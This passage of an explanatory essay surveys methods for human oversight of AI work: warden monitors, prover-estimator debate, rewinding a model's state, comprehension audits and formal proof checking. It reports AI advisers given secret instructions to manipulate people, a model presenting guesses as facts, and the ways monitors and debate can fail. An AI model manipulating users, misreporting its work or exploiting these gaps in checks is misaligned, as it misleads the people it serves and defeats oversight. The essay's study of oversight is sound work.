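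These statements are compatible, because a model can summarise code honestly on a test and still present guesses as facts in a long working session. A list of failures also doesn't show how common they are. Anthropic chose the tests, ran them and wrote the account, so it had much the same control over the evidence as any other applicant. Its description of the failures is probably the most credible part, because the company had a commercial reason to leave it out.

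### A second AI that advises the reader

If people judge an AI's account badly on their own, another AI could read it with them. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 120 people. Each participant made four decisions with help from an AI adviser: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which business strategy to propose, and which files to open to a coding agent. In two of the four, the adviser had secret instructions to steer the participant towards a particular choice, such as the weaker candidate or a fund with a high broker's fee.

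Some participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation. After each message from the adviser, the warden either sent the participant a private warning or did nothing. It couldn't block the adviser or see the adviser's private reasoning.

Manipulative advisers got the choice they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden was a weaker model than the adviser, which is encouraging for reviewers who may have to check systems more capable than any they trust. The improvement was largest for investments, at 45 points. The 19-point improvement in the hiring decision was too small to rule out chance. In simulations with other models in place of the participants, wardens cut the manipulators' success from 34.7% to 12.3%.

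Wardens also reduced trust in honest advisers, making participants 8.6 percentage points less likely to choose what those advisers recommended. In the hiring task, for example, the warden sometimes misclassified an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as manipulation.

Whether a warden does more good than harm depends on how many advisers are manipulative. If one in 20 is, a warden would prevent about 18 manipulated choices and about 82 good ones over 1,000 decisions. The two would balance only if about one adviser in five were manipulative, or if a manipulated choice did nearly five times as much harm as the loss of a good one. The loss may be smaller in practice, since people who refused the coding agent access to a folder typically offered it specific files instead.

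The participants had the facts about each option, and the manipulation was in the adviser's arguments. An AI's plan for sealing a bridge's piers with resin might never mention frost, and nothing in the text would look like pressure. The warden would already have to know about frost to warn the reviewer.

### Debate and tangled arguments

In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large software change. One system writes the change and the other looks for faults. The second system says that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first traces the calculation, and the second disputes one step. Eventually they disagree only about which version of a software library is in use, which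 the judge can look up without having to understand the whole change.

This works if the critic can find the fault. Suppose an AI argues that a bridge is safe because each of 1,000 calculations is correct. One of them is wrong, but neither the author nor the critic knows which. The critic may be certain that the argument fails somewhere, but a random guess at the faulty step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Because the critic can't support its objection, the judge sides with the author. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and by 2020 it had arisen in experiments without anyone trying to cause it.

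Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the critic's task. The author, now called the prover, still breaks its claim into smaller ones. The critic, now called the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover must then choose a claim whose probability it disputes and label that probability too high or too low. The two systems repeat these steps with that claim until they reach one a person can judge.

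In the bridge example, the estimator might give each calculation a 99.9% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are right is only about 37%. The prover can't show that any single estimate is badly wrong, because it can't locate the mistake either. The argument fails because the prover can't resolve the doubt about the calculations as a whole.

Some correct arguments fail as well. If the estimator gave each calculation a 99.99% chance of being right instead of 99.9%, the chance that all were right would rise from 37% to 90%. Few people could reliably tell 99.9% from 99.99%, so a judge has good reason to distrust an argument that depends on the difference. The authors call an argument stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on its conclusion. They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win. They also prove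 that an honest estimator can win on average against a false argument, stable or not, without much more computing than its opponent needs.

An unstable argument therefore loses even if it is correct. An engineer could make the bridge argument stable by giving the bridge enough spare strength that no single calculation matters, which would also make it safer. The case for MCAS, by contrast, depended heavily on one sensor's reading.

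The guarantee assumes that people judge the small questions correctly and that training leads both systems to debate well. It also requires two systems with opposite goals, and a judge learns little from a debate in which neither system argues for the truth.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't assume either system is truthful. A developer saves an AI system's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks a different one. No regulator could do this to a company. The system can't adjust its second answer to fit its first, because it doesn't remember the first, as long as it can't keep notes somewhere else.

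The reviewer can then check a small random sample of the judgements behind a conclusion. Suppose the conclusion could be wrong only if more than 5% of those judgements were false. If it were wrong, a sample of 100 would include at least one false judgement more than 99% of the time. In the paper's trial, the checker typically needed about 76 judgements, even when the full calculation used 67 million. The judgements came from a program that recognises handwritten digits, so the trial measured the method's efficiency, not how well people would do.

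This method also needs an argument that still holds if a few of its steps are wrong. If one wrong calculation in 1,000 is enough to bring down the bridge, a sample of 100 will miss it nine times in ten. Prover-estimator debate would at least reject an argument this fragile, while the rewinding method offers no guarantee about it.

### Asking people to explain what they approved

All these methods help a person judge an AI's work, but none checks whether the person understands it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that AI developers should test that understanding directly.

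One worry is that people approve far more AI-written work than they can follow. AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the companies. Anthropic says that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of its research and development, meaning it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. A person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

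In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. After studying it, the auditor questions the team responsible, who must answer without help from an AI. Bodkin and colleagues compare this to defending a thesis. The team must thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and how the work was done, and must be familiar with the main results. This knowledge can be spread across the team, as long as someone understands each important part. The team doesn't have to explain what inside a model makes it behave as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can.

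If the team fails, it must stop developing that work and any release that depends on it until it fixes the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

Auditors could detect a widespread problem without examining everything. If a team didn't understand one in ten pieces of work it approved, auditing 20 approved pieces at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one the team didn't understand.

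So far this is a proposal, and the evidence for it is indirect. The paper reports that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human reviewers were making fewer comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. That could mean reviewers are overwhelmed, though cleaner code would also attract fewer comments. The paper also cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. If audits had the same effect, they would improve even the reviews that weren't audited.

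A team could pass an audit and still be wrong about whether its work was safe. Boeing's engineers could have explained much of MCAS in detail, and some thought its repeated activation was harmless. An engineer might also have learned about the work from the AI's summary, and she would then leave out whatever the summary left out. The auditor therefore needs to study the work directly, because doing so can suggest questions that the summary doesn't answer.

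### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a reviewer can sometimes accept an AI's work without trusting the AI or being able to follow its reasoning. A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. It rejects a proof that leaves out a necessary step, however confident the writing.

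On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A proof checker would reject a proof if a wrong sign meant that one step didn't follow from the last. In the roughly 400 manuscripts without code, people have to find such mistakes by reading.

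OpenAI also decided which manuscripts to publish, but this selection does much less harm than it does in drug trials, because a valid proof remains valid however many times the model failed before finding it. Readers need to know about the failures only if they want to judge how good the model is at mathematics.

The checker determines whether the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what the author says it means. For example, an AI could prove that every bridge on a list can carry twenty tonnes when the list is empty. The statement is true because no bridge on the list fails, so the checker will accept the proof. Lean also has conventions that can surprise a reader, such as treating 3 minus 5 as 0 in the natural numbers. Someone who overlooks this may prove a statement that looks like an important theorem but is much weaker. A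 sign error in the statement could also pass the checker if the altered statement happened to be provable.

A theorem's statement and definitions are usually much shorter than its proof, so checking them takes less work, but it still takes an expert. An earlier version of the paper on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. A proof checker would not have accepted a proof of a theorem that didn't follow from its definition, but it could not have determined whether the corrected definition describes the arguments that people ought to trust.

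Parts of a plan can also take this form. Boeing could in principle have supplied a proof that its software never moved the stabiliser by more than 2.5 degrees in one activation, and the FAA could have relied on it without trusting Boeing. But the proof would have covered only what the software did with the sensor's reading, not whether the reading was right or how a pilot would respond. To prove that the aircraft was safe, Boeing would have had to state its assumptions about sensors and pilots formally, and the checker would have accepted an assumed pilot reaction time of four seconds as readily as one of ten.
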